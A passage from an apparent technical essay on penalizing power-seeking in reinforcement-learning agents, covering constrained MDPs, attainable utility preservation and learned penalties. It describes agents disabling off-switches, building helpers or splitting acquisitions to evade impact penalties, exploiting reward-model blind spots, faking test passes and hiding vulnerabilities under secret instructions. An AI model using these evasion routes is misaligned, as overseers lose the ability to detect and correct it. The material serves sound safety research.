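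The step size η controls how strongly λ reacts. The designer doesn't have to estimate the return advantage of power, because λ keeps rising as long as the agent gains more from power than it loses to the penalty. The method works on average over the rounds, even if the agent becomes more far-sighted and the penalty has to rise from 9.4 to 99.4.

Suppose η = 60 in the two-policy example, λ starts at 0, and the agent finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. It acquires power in the first three rounds, and each time λ rises by 60 × 0.8 = 48, to 48, 96 and 144. At 144 the agent switches to the modest policy, and λ falls by 60 × 0.2 = 12 per round, to 132, 120, 108 and 96. At 96 the penalty is again too small to deter the agent, so it acquires power, λ returns to 144, and the cycle repeats. The agent acquires power in one round out of five and earns 30 points on average. These long-run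 averages are exactly right, but the agent doesn't follow the right policy in any single round. If the company stops training at an arbitrary point in the cycle, it has a one in five chance of deploying an agent that always takes the rights.

A smaller step keeps λ closer to 100, but the agent still switches between the two extremes. In real training, the agent also takes time to respond to a change in λ, and λ keeps moving in the meantime. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe the result as unsafe behavior while λ is still small and excessive caution once it is too large. In a monitoring experiment by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier for one region passed the critical value of 1 after about 382,000 training episodes, but the agent changed its behavior only after about 390,000. Noisy cost estimates from small batches also keep λ from settling.

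Szepesvári argues that many methods adjust λ slowly when they should adjust the policy slowly instead. He simulated a single choice between two actions, where the agent must take the less rewarding action at least half the time. When λ changed quickly and the policy slowly, the probability of taking that action settled at one half, with some oscillation. When the policy changed quickly and λ slowly, the probability kept swinging between 0 and 1. He wrote in 2020 that almost all papers with two learning speeds had the policy change quickly and λ slowly.

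Other remedies change the update itself. Ramirez and colleagues recommend a PI controller when the basic method oscillates. It sets λ from both the current and the accumulated excess. Responding to the current excess damps the oscillation, and with enough damping the controller finds the correct solution to their cosine example at every limit they tested. Belouadah and colleagues add a correction that acts only while the agent exceeds the limit. The correction is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy, so that the agent returns to the limit quickly without overshooting. Rozada and colleagues add small quadratic terms to the Lagrangian, which makes the last policy converge, though to the solution of a slightly different problem.

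Guarantees for the basic method usually apply to averages over rounds. Ding and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the average loss of return and the average violation shrink in proportion to 1/√T. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, object that caution in one round can cancel a violation in another, and that averaging the parameters of several neural networks can't be expected to produce a sensible policy.

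### Making the price part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They include λ in the state and train one policy to produce the best behavior for every value of λ. After training, the software continues to compare what the agent has done with the limits at the end of each short period and adjust λ, and the agent switches behavior accordingly.

In the monitoring problem, the multiplier for a region tracks how far the agent is behind on the time it must spend there. Once the shortfall is large enough, the agent goes to the region and stays until it has made up the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent satisfies the limits in the long run with probability 1, and that its average return is below the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. In a larger test with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the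 agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

An agent with a limit on power would behave similarly, holding administrator rights for a while and then doing without them until λ had fallen. This is reasonable if the agent can give the rights back and the harm is proportional to how long it holds them. It fails for Russell's robot, whose button permanently disposes of the human, because no later good behavior can bring the average back within the limit. The method also depends on the agent treating λ as fixed. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the λ update switched off during training, so the agent never learns that its actions affect λ. An agent trained with the update running might learn to behave well for a while to lower the penalty on power later.

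### Penalizing only the excess

A designer can also obtain the right mixture with a fixed coefficient by penalizing only cost above the limit:

R(π) − κ · max(0, C(π) − d)

In the two-policy example with κ = 150, the agent incurs no penalty if its probability of acquiring power is at most 0.2. Above 0.2, each further percentage point adds 1 point of return but 1.5 points of penalty, so the best probability is exactly 0.2. In optimization theory, this is called an exact penalty because a finite coefficient gives the same solution as the constrained problem.

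Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. In fact, κ has to be strictly larger, because at κ = 100 in the example, every probability from 0.2 to 1 earns 30 points, so an agent that always acquires power is also optimal.

A margin above λ* also helps when the agent is imperfectly trained. If its penalized return is within δ points of the best, it exceeds the limit by at most δ/(κ − λ*). With κ = 110, an agent 1 point short of the best can exceed the limit by 0.1, whereas with κ = 200 it would have to be 10 points short to exceed it by that much. However, Zhang and colleagues also prove that a larger κ increases the worst-case error from estimating the penalty with data from the previous policy, so they advise against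 making κ arbitrarily large.

Smooth penalties lack this exactness. If the designer squares the excess and multiplies it by β, the penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so a small violation is always worthwhile. The agent exceeds the limit by λ*/(2β), which approaches zero only as β goes to infinity. A log barrier instead makes the agent stop short of the limit d, because it adds a multiple of the logarithm of the unused budget to the return, and this term falls without bound as the agent approaches d. The table shows the best policy under each penalty in the two-policy example.

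| Penalty | Probability of acquiring power | Return before penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 90 points per unit of cost | 1 | 110 |
| 110 points per unit of cost | 0 | 10 |
| 150 points per unit of excess | 0.2 | 30 |
| 1,000 times the squared excess | 0.25 | 35 |
| 10,000 times the squared excess | 0.205 | 30.5 |
| Log barrier with weight 1 | 0.19 | 29 |

An approximate answer may be good enough. Wolf and colleagues prove that, with a squared penalty, the final policy comes as close as the designer wants to both the limit and the best value. Their proof doesn't need Slater's condition. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses an exact penalty but, somewhat like a barrier, applies it before the agent reaches the limit. In each update, the agent may use only a fraction of its remaining budget before the penalty starts. If the fraction is one half, the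 agent in the example could move from a probability of 0 to 0.1, then to 0.15 and 0.175, approaching the limit from below.

With an exact penalty, whether the agent loses points for another acquisition depends on its average cost over many jobs, so the penalty isn't per-step in the usual sense. The software can't determine that average from a single action, so it has to estimate it and switch the penalty on or off for the whole batch. If the designer applies the formula to each job separately, it becomes an ordinary acquisition penalty. A job in which the agent takes power has a cost of 1, which exceeds the limit by 0.8, so the agent loses 0.8κ. The agent then always takes power if κ is below 125 and never does if κ is above 125.

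### Limits that someone can check

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default whenever a requirement is not negotiable. They criticize penalties on the whole cost and explicitly exempt penalties on the excess. Besides the mathematical problem, they note that a suitable coefficient is hard to find. When they wanted a network with half its parameters removed, a systematic search took seven training runs. In another test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70 percent to one class. None of 20 coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, whereas 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. At the target, the classifier was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent for the closest fixed penalty. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient.

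They also make an argument about accountability that applies directly to power. An auditor can check the statement "The agent takes administrator rights in at most one job out of five" against the agent's behavior, whereas "The penalty for administrator rights is 100 points" doesn't describe behavior. If an engineer lowers the penalty to 95 to improve performance, the change looks like routine tuning, but in the two-policy example it raises the rate of acquisition to 100 percent.

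A limit has practical drawbacks, several of which Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. If the quantity being limited is only a rough proxy with no natural threshold, as many measures of power are, a sharp boundary may be arbitrary, and a penalty may describe the designer's wishes better. The limit may also be impossible to satisfy, in which case λ never stops growing. This would happen in the office example if the company set the limit at zero while a faulty program occasionally gave the agent the rights. The designer could at least notice λ growing, whereas a fixed penalty would give no such sign.

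Nor does λ rise in response to power that the software doesn't count, such as the use of a colleague's open session.

Finally, an agent that stays within a limit in training may exceed it afterwards. Suppose one training job in ten contains a stray password. An agent that takes the rights whenever it finds a password stays well within a limit of one job in five, so λ falls to zero. If half the jobs in the real office contain a password, the same agent takes the rights in half of all its jobs there.

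## Penalties on changes in the agent's power

A limit on administrator rights misses the colleague's open session because someone has to list in advance what counts as power. Some penalties don't need such a list. The software estimates how much the agent could achieve after taking an action and after doing nothing, then deducts points for the difference. Because these estimates measure what the agent could achieve over the long run, the penalty can grow with the horizon, as the gain from power does.

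### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), the best-known method of this kind. AUP was meant to protect designers from their own mistakes, because a designer may correct a faulty reward function only after the agent has broken the equipment. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many goals roughly constant probably also keeps the right goal within reach, even if nobody has written that goal down.

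The designer first chooses some auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could expect on that goal if it took action a now and then did its best at that goal. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty adds up the changes across all the goals:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent is then trained on the reward

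R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

where Scale(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Here λ is a weight that the designer picks, not a multiplier derived from a limit. The scaling term is there because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary, and without it, doubling those rewards would double the penalty. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals while it works. They only measure its abilities, and in the gridworld tests five randomly generated goals were enough.

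Suppose the office agent has two auxiliary goals, processing payroll and drafting contracts, and can complete 0.5 items of either per step. The administrator rights would raise its payroll rate to 0.7 and leave its contract rate unchanged. At γ = 0.99, the Q-value for payroll is 0.99 × 70 = 69.3 if the agent takes the rights, and 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 if it does nothing and so misses its only chance to take them. The Q-value for contracts is 49.5 either way. The penalty is 19.8 and the scale is 99, so the agent loses 19.8λ/99 = 0.2λ points by taking the rights. It loses nothing by clearing an invoice, because that doesn't affect either ability.

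### The scaling term and the horizon

Without the scaling term, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the incentive. At γ = 0.99, the agent would lose 19.8λ points for a return advantage of 9.4, so λ has to exceed 0.47. At γ = 0.999, it would lose 199.8λ points for an advantage of 99.4, so λ has to exceed 0.4975. Setting λ = 0.5 would therefore be enough however close γ came to 1.

The scaling term removes this benefit. The penalty and the scale both contain the factor γ/(1 − γ), which cancels, so the agent loses 0.2λ points at any horizon. λ has to exceed 47 at γ = 0.99 and 497 at γ = 0.999 to deter the agent.

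Weights that large can keep the agent from finishing its task. If an action ends the agent's activity, all its auxiliary Q-values drop to zero, so the penalty equals the scale it is divided by and the agent loses λ points. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. With λ = 47, the office agent would lose 47 points for clearing an invoice if that completed the job and shut the agent down.

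Even without scaling, the result depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. If the rights helped with invoices but not with payroll or contracts, the penalty would be zero.

### Three baselines

Researchers have tried three baselines for such penalties: the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, and the state after doing nothing at the current step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared them using AUP's measure and one of their own. Their measure starts from the reachability ρ(x, y) of a state y from a state x. This is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the trip takes under the best policy. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss over all states y:

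(1/|S|) Σ max(ρ(b, y) − ρ(s, y), 0)

where s is the current state, b is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states.

When the baseline is the starting state, the agent also loses points for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, but under both measures it took the dish off the belt, because the starting state would be unreachable once the customer had eaten.

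The second baseline avoids this, since the customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts. But it gives the agent a reason to undo good work. In another test, the agent earned 50 points for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have broken it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase brought a penalty on every later step. Under every penalty on absolute changes, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

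This recurring penalty is useful for limiting power. The office agent has a payroll value of 70 for as long as it holds the rights, compared with 50 if it had never acted, so it loses 0.2λ points on every step. With this holding penalty, λ = 0.5 is enough at any horizon, even with the scaling term. The incentive to undo also helps when it leads the agent to give the rights back. But it applies equally to useful improvements, so an agent that corrected a faulty payroll form would have a reason to restore the fault.

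AUP normally uses the third baseline, doing nothing at this step. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, when it makes the change, and has no reason to reverse it later. AUP is therefore an acquisition penalty, and it can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so the penalty for disabling it at once is only 1 point. Comparing with being shut down would make the penalty 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments.

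The office has the same problem if the password stays available. An agent pursuing payroll could do nothing now and take the rights on the next step, so the penalty before scaling falls from 19.8 to 0.69. One remedy is to simulate several more steps of inaction in both cases before comparing the values. Turner and colleagues simulated nine steps, which detects the shutdown but would miss anything slower. Krakovna and colleagues instead combined the comparisons at all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones.

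Inaction isn't always a safe reference either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. A robot driver compared with that reference wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Whether a penalty covers gains as well as losses matters as much as its baseline. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so an agent can gain power without penalty. When Turner and colleagues restricted AUP to losses, the agent disabled its off-switch, because the penalty didn't cover the abilities it gained by staying on. When AUP penalized both gains and losses and used the nine-step simulation, it passed all five of their tests, including the off-switch test. The method in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also makes a comparison with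 inaction at each step, but it penalizes only negative effects on the environment. That suits its aim of avoiding damage, but it wouldn't deter an agent from taking a password if doing so harmed nothing.

### Capping the reward for the task

A different way to keep the gain from outgrowing the penalty is to limit the gain. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that an AI should maximize

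U = u − μR

where u is its utility from the task, R measures its impact on the world and μ is a weight. Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. One version of R compares the two worlds on billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

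They require u to have an upper bound that the AI can approach without much difficulty, and R to have none, so that no gain in u can make up for a large enough impact. The version of R just described doesn't meet this requirement, because it is a difference between two probabilities and can't exceed 1. With that version, μ has to be larger than the whole range of u to rule out the most extreme impacts.

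The bound has to apply to the total return, which can grow with the horizon even if the reward at each step is bounded. With a fixed cap on the total, a longer horizon makes power less valuable. Suppose the company stops awarding points once the office agent's discounted total reaches 52. At γ = 0.99, honest work brings 50 points, so the rights are worth 2 points instead of 9.4. At γ = 0.999, honest work reaches 52 points after about 110 steps, so the rights are worth nothing.

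A cap doesn't remove every incentive, because power can also make success more certain, as it did for Russell's coffee robot.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a bounded task reward with four more heavily weighted safety terms, one of them a form of AUP. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, suitable weights make the agent defer to a human and leave its off-switch alone. For a series of decisions, the safety terms must outweigh what competes with them by margins greater than 2B·γ/(1 − γ), where B is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward.

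At γ = 0.99, that is 198 times B. Nayebi suggests increasing the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this also increases B. The margin for the AUP term can't exceed that term's weight, which is the smallest of the four and therefore less than a quarter of B. So the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means an effective horizon of little more than one step.

### Using the agent's own goal as the measure

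In 2020, Turner tried to adapt AUP to agents much more capable than people. He worried that such an agent could keep its ability to achieve auxiliary goals constant while becoming far better at achieving its own goal. For instance, it might build a machine that restrains it whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal. Since agents usually want power to achieve their own goal, he proposed measuring power by that goal alone.

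This required further changes. An agent penalized for everything that improves its return would lose points for ordinary rewards, so Turner compared only the values of the next states and ignored the immediate reward. He penalized only increases, since an agent should be free to use up an opportunity. He also replaced the scaling term, which had made the penalty smaller as the agent became more powerful, with the disadvantage of inaction, meaning the return the agent gives up if it does nothing for one step. The penalty became

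λ · max(E[V(s′)] − E[V(s″)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here V and Q are the optimal values for the original task, s′ is the state after the action and s″ is the state after doing nothing.

In the office at γ = 0.99, the future is worth 60 points with the rights and 50 without them, a difference of 10. The disadvantage of inaction is 59.4 − 49.5 = 9.9, so the agent loses 10λ/9.9 ≈ 1.01λ points when it takes the rights. More generally, the penalty can't exceed λ/γ for any action that earns at least as much immediate reward as doing nothing.

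This cap brings back the horizon problem. Once the agent has the rights, it loses no further points, because its future is worth 60 whether it works or pauses. The total penalty is therefore about λ, while the gain grows with the horizon. The table shows the smallest λ that deters the agent under each version of the penalty.

| Penalty | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP without scaling, compared with doing nothing now | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
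| AUP with scaling, compared with doing nothing now | 2.0 | 47 | 497 |
| AUP with scaling, compared with never having acted | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Own goal, divided by the disadvantage of inaction | 0.36 | 9.3 | 99.3 |

The revised penalty does recur when an agent works toward a distant reward. Suppose a robot needs 20 steps to fetch a coffee. Each of the first 19 steps brings the coffee closer than a pause would, so the robot loses about λ points on each. At γ = 0.99, these losses add up to 17.6λ, while the coffee is worth 0.83. The robot stays where it is if λ exceeds 0.047, but λ has to be about 200 times as large to keep the office agent away from the password, which would give it a quick, permanent gain in power.

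Turner tested the revised penalty in the off-switch gridworld, where the agent can reach the goal only if it disables the switch first. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the level. The simple version of AUP, which doesn't simulate further steps, disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. The revised version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

This improves the threshold, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned to respect the switch. Under the simple version, the only large penalty is for reaching the goal, which ends the level, and with λ above 1 the goal is no longer worth reaching. Under the revised version, Turner notes, the penalty comes from following the best route before the goal. A threshold of 1/8 is roughly what eight penalized steps would produce, so the same agent might refuse to walk to a similarly distant goal in a level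 with no switch. Krakovna suggested a more informative test, in which an agent can complete its task with or without taking over, or do nothing.

### Helpers and self-imposed limits

Stuart Armstrong found a way around these penalties that doesn't depend on the size of λ. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he describes an agent that builds a helper and lets it do the work. Under AUP's usual baseline, doing nothing never brings a penalty, so an agent that stays idle once the helper is running could be penalized only for building it.

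In the office, the agent could write a program that takes the administrator rights and clears invoices at the faster rate. If the program ignores the agent's instructions, the agent is no better at payroll or contracts than before. Its auxiliary Q-values are the same as if it had done nothing, so the penalty is zero, but the agent still gets the points for the invoices. This works only if the agent gives up control of the program. If the program obeyed the agent, an agent pursuing payroll could use it too, and the agent's measured power would rise.

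Simulating further steps of inaction doesn't reliably close the loophole. If the agent's idleness looks the same in the simulation as in reality, the helper can't tell when it is free to act. But the comparison then works like one against a baseline in which the agent never acted, and Armstrong shows that a helper can evade much of that penalty too. The agent must not gain certain abilities, while its helper can have them as long as it doesn't use them. Penalties on losing power are harder to evade, so the objection is stronger against AUP than against relative reachability.

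The agent can also avoid the penalty without a helper. In one of Armstrong's gridworlds, the agent loses points for walking near a red button because it could turn and press the button. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can take the shortcut past the button without a penalty. Any measure based on what the agent could do later has this weakness, because the agent can influence what it will be able to do.

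Turner hoped that using the agent's own goal would help, since an agent can't hide an improvement in its ability to pursue a goal from a measure of that same ability. Armstrong replied with a helper whose behavior depends on when the agent finishes it. If the agent finishes on time, the helper holds it back for one step before starting work. If the agent finishes a step late, the helper starts at once. Building and pausing then lead to the same future value at every step, so the penalty is zero. (Turner's rule for a zero denominator would make the agent pause when the two are exactly tied, but a small immediate reward for building breaks the tie, and the penalty ignores immediate rewards.)

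Turner largely accepted the objection, but he said he would be surprised if it were fatal. He argued that people had declared AUP unworkable over several earlier problems that turned out to be fixable design choices. He also conceded that this problem had persisted through all his revisions, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix. Two years later, in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he presented AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and said he had no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

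### Too strict or too weak

A more general objection is that there may be no right value of λ. Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a weight so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI becomes useful. They warned that this might pass through a million harmless settings and then jump to a dangerous one. There may be no safe setting, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the development of other AIs.

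Turner answered that a designer needs only a clear gap between the penalties for catastrophic and acceptable plans. If every catastrophic plan brings, say, ten times the penalty of the most disruptive plan the designer would accept, then slowly lowering λ will produce a useful plan before a catastrophic one. This reasoning is sound but requires a measure that ranks plans correctly. The own-goal penalty ranks them incorrectly in the coffee and office examples, where a harmless errand brings a larger total penalty than a permanent gain in power.

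Krakovna and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah made a similar criticism of that version. Since the same goal defines both the reward and the penalty, Krakovna expected an agent to either do nothing or maximize its reward, depending on λ. She also doubted that power was the right thing to measure. An AI that designs viruses would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for accidentally releasing a virus that killed everyone.

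Turner defended the underlying idea with the example of a factory manager whose boss demands many paperclips but forbids any increase in production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent breakdowns. Shah replied that the instruction makes sense only because the boss has said what counts as capacity, and that it is still unclear whether the manager may repair machines, lengthen shifts or buy better steel. Shah's argument is more convincing, since the boss's instruction relies on the kind of list that a general measure of power was supposed to replace.

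Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set λ from observed losses. They replace AUP's Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models, and penalize an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. After each action, even once the agent is in use, the software compares the observed loss, a number between 0 and 1, with the average loss α that the designer will tolerate, and adjusts λ in the same way as the multiplier in a constrained MDP. They prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, weaker models restrained a stronger one with malicious goals, and the measured violation rates closely matched the targets.

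The guarantee relies on the agent choosing the cautious default once λ is large enough, so the method deliberately falls back on the inaction that critics of AUP object to. It also relies on someone noticing the harm, and because it covers only an average, it offers little protection if the first violation is irreversible. Raising λ cannot stop an action that every overseer scores the same as the default, because the penalty for that action is zero at any λ. An agent could therefore build a helper without penalty if doing so left those scores unchanged.

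## Penalties learned from human feedback

Rohin Shah objected to general measures of power, arguing that an instruction not to gain power only makes sense once somebody has said what counts as gaining it. Human raters can often judge this case by case. Someone who sees the office agent use a colleague's open session will object, even if no rule mentions sessions. Developers therefore often train a penalty on people's judgments instead of writing a formula.

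### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes two steps. First, people compare pairs of texts, and developers train a reward model to predict which text a person prefers. Developers then train the language model to produce texts that the reward model scores highly. For an agent, the texts can be records of its actions, and a low score acts as a penalty.

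Most reward models convert scores into predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r is the score:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly between A and B. A 1-point lead for A predicts that 73 percent of raters prefer A, and a 4.6-point lead predicts 99 percent. Developers adjust the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

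Raters' choices are noisy. In the studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other in 68 to 72 percent of comparisons and with the researchers in 63 to 77 percent. Raters would probably agree more often when judging the theft of a password than when judging which of two summaries reads better.

### What comparisons leave open

Score differences reflect how consistently raters prefer one option to another, rather than how much worse the other option is. Suppose 99 in 100 raters prefer an agent that ignores a stray password to one that uses it, and 99 in 100 prefer a correctly addressed invoice to a misaddressed one. Both mistakes then lower the score by 4.6 points, although the misaddressed invoice is trivial.

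The comparisons also don't determine how much the score should count relative to task reward, so the designer has to choose a weight w and add w times the score to the points for cleared invoices. At γ = 0.99, w must exceed 2.05 to outweigh the return advantage of 9.4 points. At γ = 0.999, the advantage is 99.4 points, so w must exceed 21.6. The raters' answers are the same in both cases because nobody asked them how long the agent would keep the rights.

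A larger weight also magnifies everything else in the score. If 62 percent of raters prefer a friendly email to a curt one, the two emails' scores differ by about 0.5 points. A weight of w = 21.6 raises that difference to 10.8 points, so the agent would give up more than 20 steps of invoice work to make one email friendlier.

If raters only compare two actions in the same state, adding any number to the scores of all actions in that state leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore can't determine whether states in which the agent holds the rights score higher or lower overall than states in which it doesn't. This matters for agents that act over many steps, though not for a chatbot that gives one answer and stops. If the network happens to score every action 0.1 points higher once the agent has the rights, then with w = 1 and γ = 0.99 the agent collects another 9.9 points, an accidental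 reward for holding power. Raters can prevent this by comparing whole jobs, including jobs with and without the rights.

Some developers train two networks, a reward model for usefulness and a cost model for harm. Raters also mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, so that a cost of zero is the boundary between the two. The designer can then set a limit on the expected cost, as in a constrained MDP. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, which weights cost against reward, to meet that limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess w.

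### Missed violations and false alarms

If the reward model flags an act with probability q, a penalty of c has an expected size of qc, so the designer must divide the break-even penalty by q. Better evidence raises q and so lowers the penalty needed. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, summarized in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 percent of cases in which the model ended its tests early to fake a pass. A monitor that also read the model's written reasoning caught 95 percent. For the office agent at γ = 0.99, these detection rates would require acquisition penalties of 15.7 and 9.9 points.

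The factor 1/q is right only if every violation is equally likely to be detected, as with random audits. A reward model normally gives the same record the same score every time, so a detection rate of 60 percent may mean that it always flags six of ten routes to the rights and never flags the other four. An optimal policy uses one of those four, and no penalty is large enough to deter it, because the penalty is never applied.

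Agents have learned to exploit errors in rewards based on human feedback. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a simulated robot that people were training to grab a ball. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the ball so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the raters rewarded it. Language models have also learned to write text that a reward model scores very highly and human raters score badly. Ngo and colleagues conclude more generally that "penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior". Penalizing the cases that supervisors catch also teaches the model which cases they miss, and the result can look just like better behavior. Ngo and colleagues expect the problem to worsen once models know enough about their own training to predict what supervisors will notice.

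False alarms limit the penalty from the other side. Suppose the reward model flags ordinary invoice work with probability f. Since the step on which the agent takes the rights replaces an ordinary step, the penalty has to satisfy

c(q − f) > return advantage of power

but each ordinary step now loses an average of fc points. With q = 0.6 and f = 0.01, the penalty must be about 16 points at γ = 0.99, which takes away 0.16 of the 0.5 points that an average step earns. At γ = 0.999 it must be about 168 points. Work then loses 1.68 points per step, and the agent does better by sitting idle, assuming the reward model never flags idleness. For the agent to leave the password alone and still work, f must be below about a twentieth of q at γ = 0.99 and a two-hundredth at γ = 0.999. A more far-sighted agent therefore needs a more accurate reward model as well as a larger penalty.

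### The bound of Overman and Bayati

The appendix to Overman and Bayati's 2026 paper expresses the same trade-off as a bound on the weight. Their agent picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action and Δ is the total amount by which the overseers' scores differ from their scores for a safe default. Let B be the largest amount by which U for any available action exceeds U for the default, and let κ be the smallest Δ of any harmful action. The agent never chooses a harmful action if

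λ ≥ B/κ

A harmful action gains at most B over the default and loses at least λκ, so it can't do better than the default when λκ is at least B. Overman and Bayati have the agent break ties in favor of the default. The result holds only if every situation has a harmless default, B is finite and κ is above zero.

Suppose ten overseers score the office agent's actions between 0 and 1, and each scores using the password 0.2 lower than ignoring it, so κ is 2. If U is the agent's estimate of its long-run return and the password offers the largest gain, B is 9.4 and the weight λ must be at least 4.7. At γ = 0.999, B is 99.4 and λ must be at least 49.7. B grows with the horizon, but κ can't exceed 10 here because each overseer's scores for the two actions can differ by at most 1, so λ must increase to compensate.

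Overseers' errors can reduce κ by up to twice their total size, because an error can both raise the harmful action's score and lower the default action's. If each overseer could be wrong by 0.05, the errors would total up to 0.5 and κ could fall from 2 to 1, which would double the required weight to 9.4. If each could be wrong by 0.1, κ could fall to zero, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

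Overman and Bayati's method raises λ after observed harm, so the designer doesn't need to know B or κ. But missed harms loosen the guarantee. If reviewers notice a random 60 percent of harms, holding noticed harms to 5 percent of actions allows a true harm rate of up to 8.3 percent. Overman and Bayati similarly prove that any persistent error in the recorded losses can add its full size to the long-run rate.

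Their software experiment also measures how much caution reduces performance. A Claude model wrote three patches for each of 300 programming issues, and in half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Always choosing the least thorough patch solved 12.0 percent of the issues safely. Always choosing the most thorough solved 29.0 percent, but 55.0 percent of those patches carried a vulnerability. With a target of 5 percent, the overseers met the target exactly and solved 14.3 percent. Almost half of the most thorough patches had no vulnerability, so perfect overseers could have let those through. These overseers, smaller models that each saw the patch and four random files, evidently couldn't identify them well enough.

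### One acquisition in many small steps

An agent can also lower κ by splitting an acquisition into smaller steps. Suppose it collects the administrator rights through 20 separate permissions. If raters' objections were proportional to the power gained, each step would lower the score by 0.23 instead of 4.6, and the total penalty would stay the same.

In practice, small objections tend to go unrecorded. A score difference of 0.23 means that 56 percent of raters prefer the agent not to request the permission, and the designer would need about 600 comparisons per step to distinguish that reliably from an even split. Rounding is a worse problem. If an overseer scores in whole numbers from 1 to 10 and would deduct 4 points for the full acquisition, ten steps that each deserve a deduction of 0.4 may all round to zero. In the version of Overman and Bayati's bound for graded harms, the weight that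 excludes actions above a certain level of harm is inversely proportional to that level, so the designer may need 20 times the weight to exclude steps a twentieth as harmful.

Sometimes a series of steps is objectionable even though no single step is. Permission to read the staff directory, reset forgotten passwords or approve routine requests could each be reasonable, but all three together let the agent approve its own access to anything. A rater who sees only the request for the third permission has no reason to refuse it.

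The better remedy is to show raters everything the agent can now access and have them judge it as a whole. Their answers then support a holding penalty, which doesn't depend on how many steps the agent took to gain that access. This penalty also avoids a weakness of penalties that compare each action with a default at the same moment, because once the agent has 19 permissions, the default already includes them.

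### The case for learned penalties

These problems are serious, but learned penalties have advantages over a formula because raters can foresee consequences. When the only penalty for using the password came at an audit 1,000 steps later, it had to be about 218,000 points at γ = 0.99. A rater who understands what the audit will find can object at once, and then a penalty of a little over 9.4 points is enough. A rater who knows that the agent will run for years can also object more strongly than one who thinks it will finish on Friday, provided the designer asks for the size of the harm and not only for a preference. Approval-based training goes further by replacing an action's later rewards with the rater's judgment of that action.

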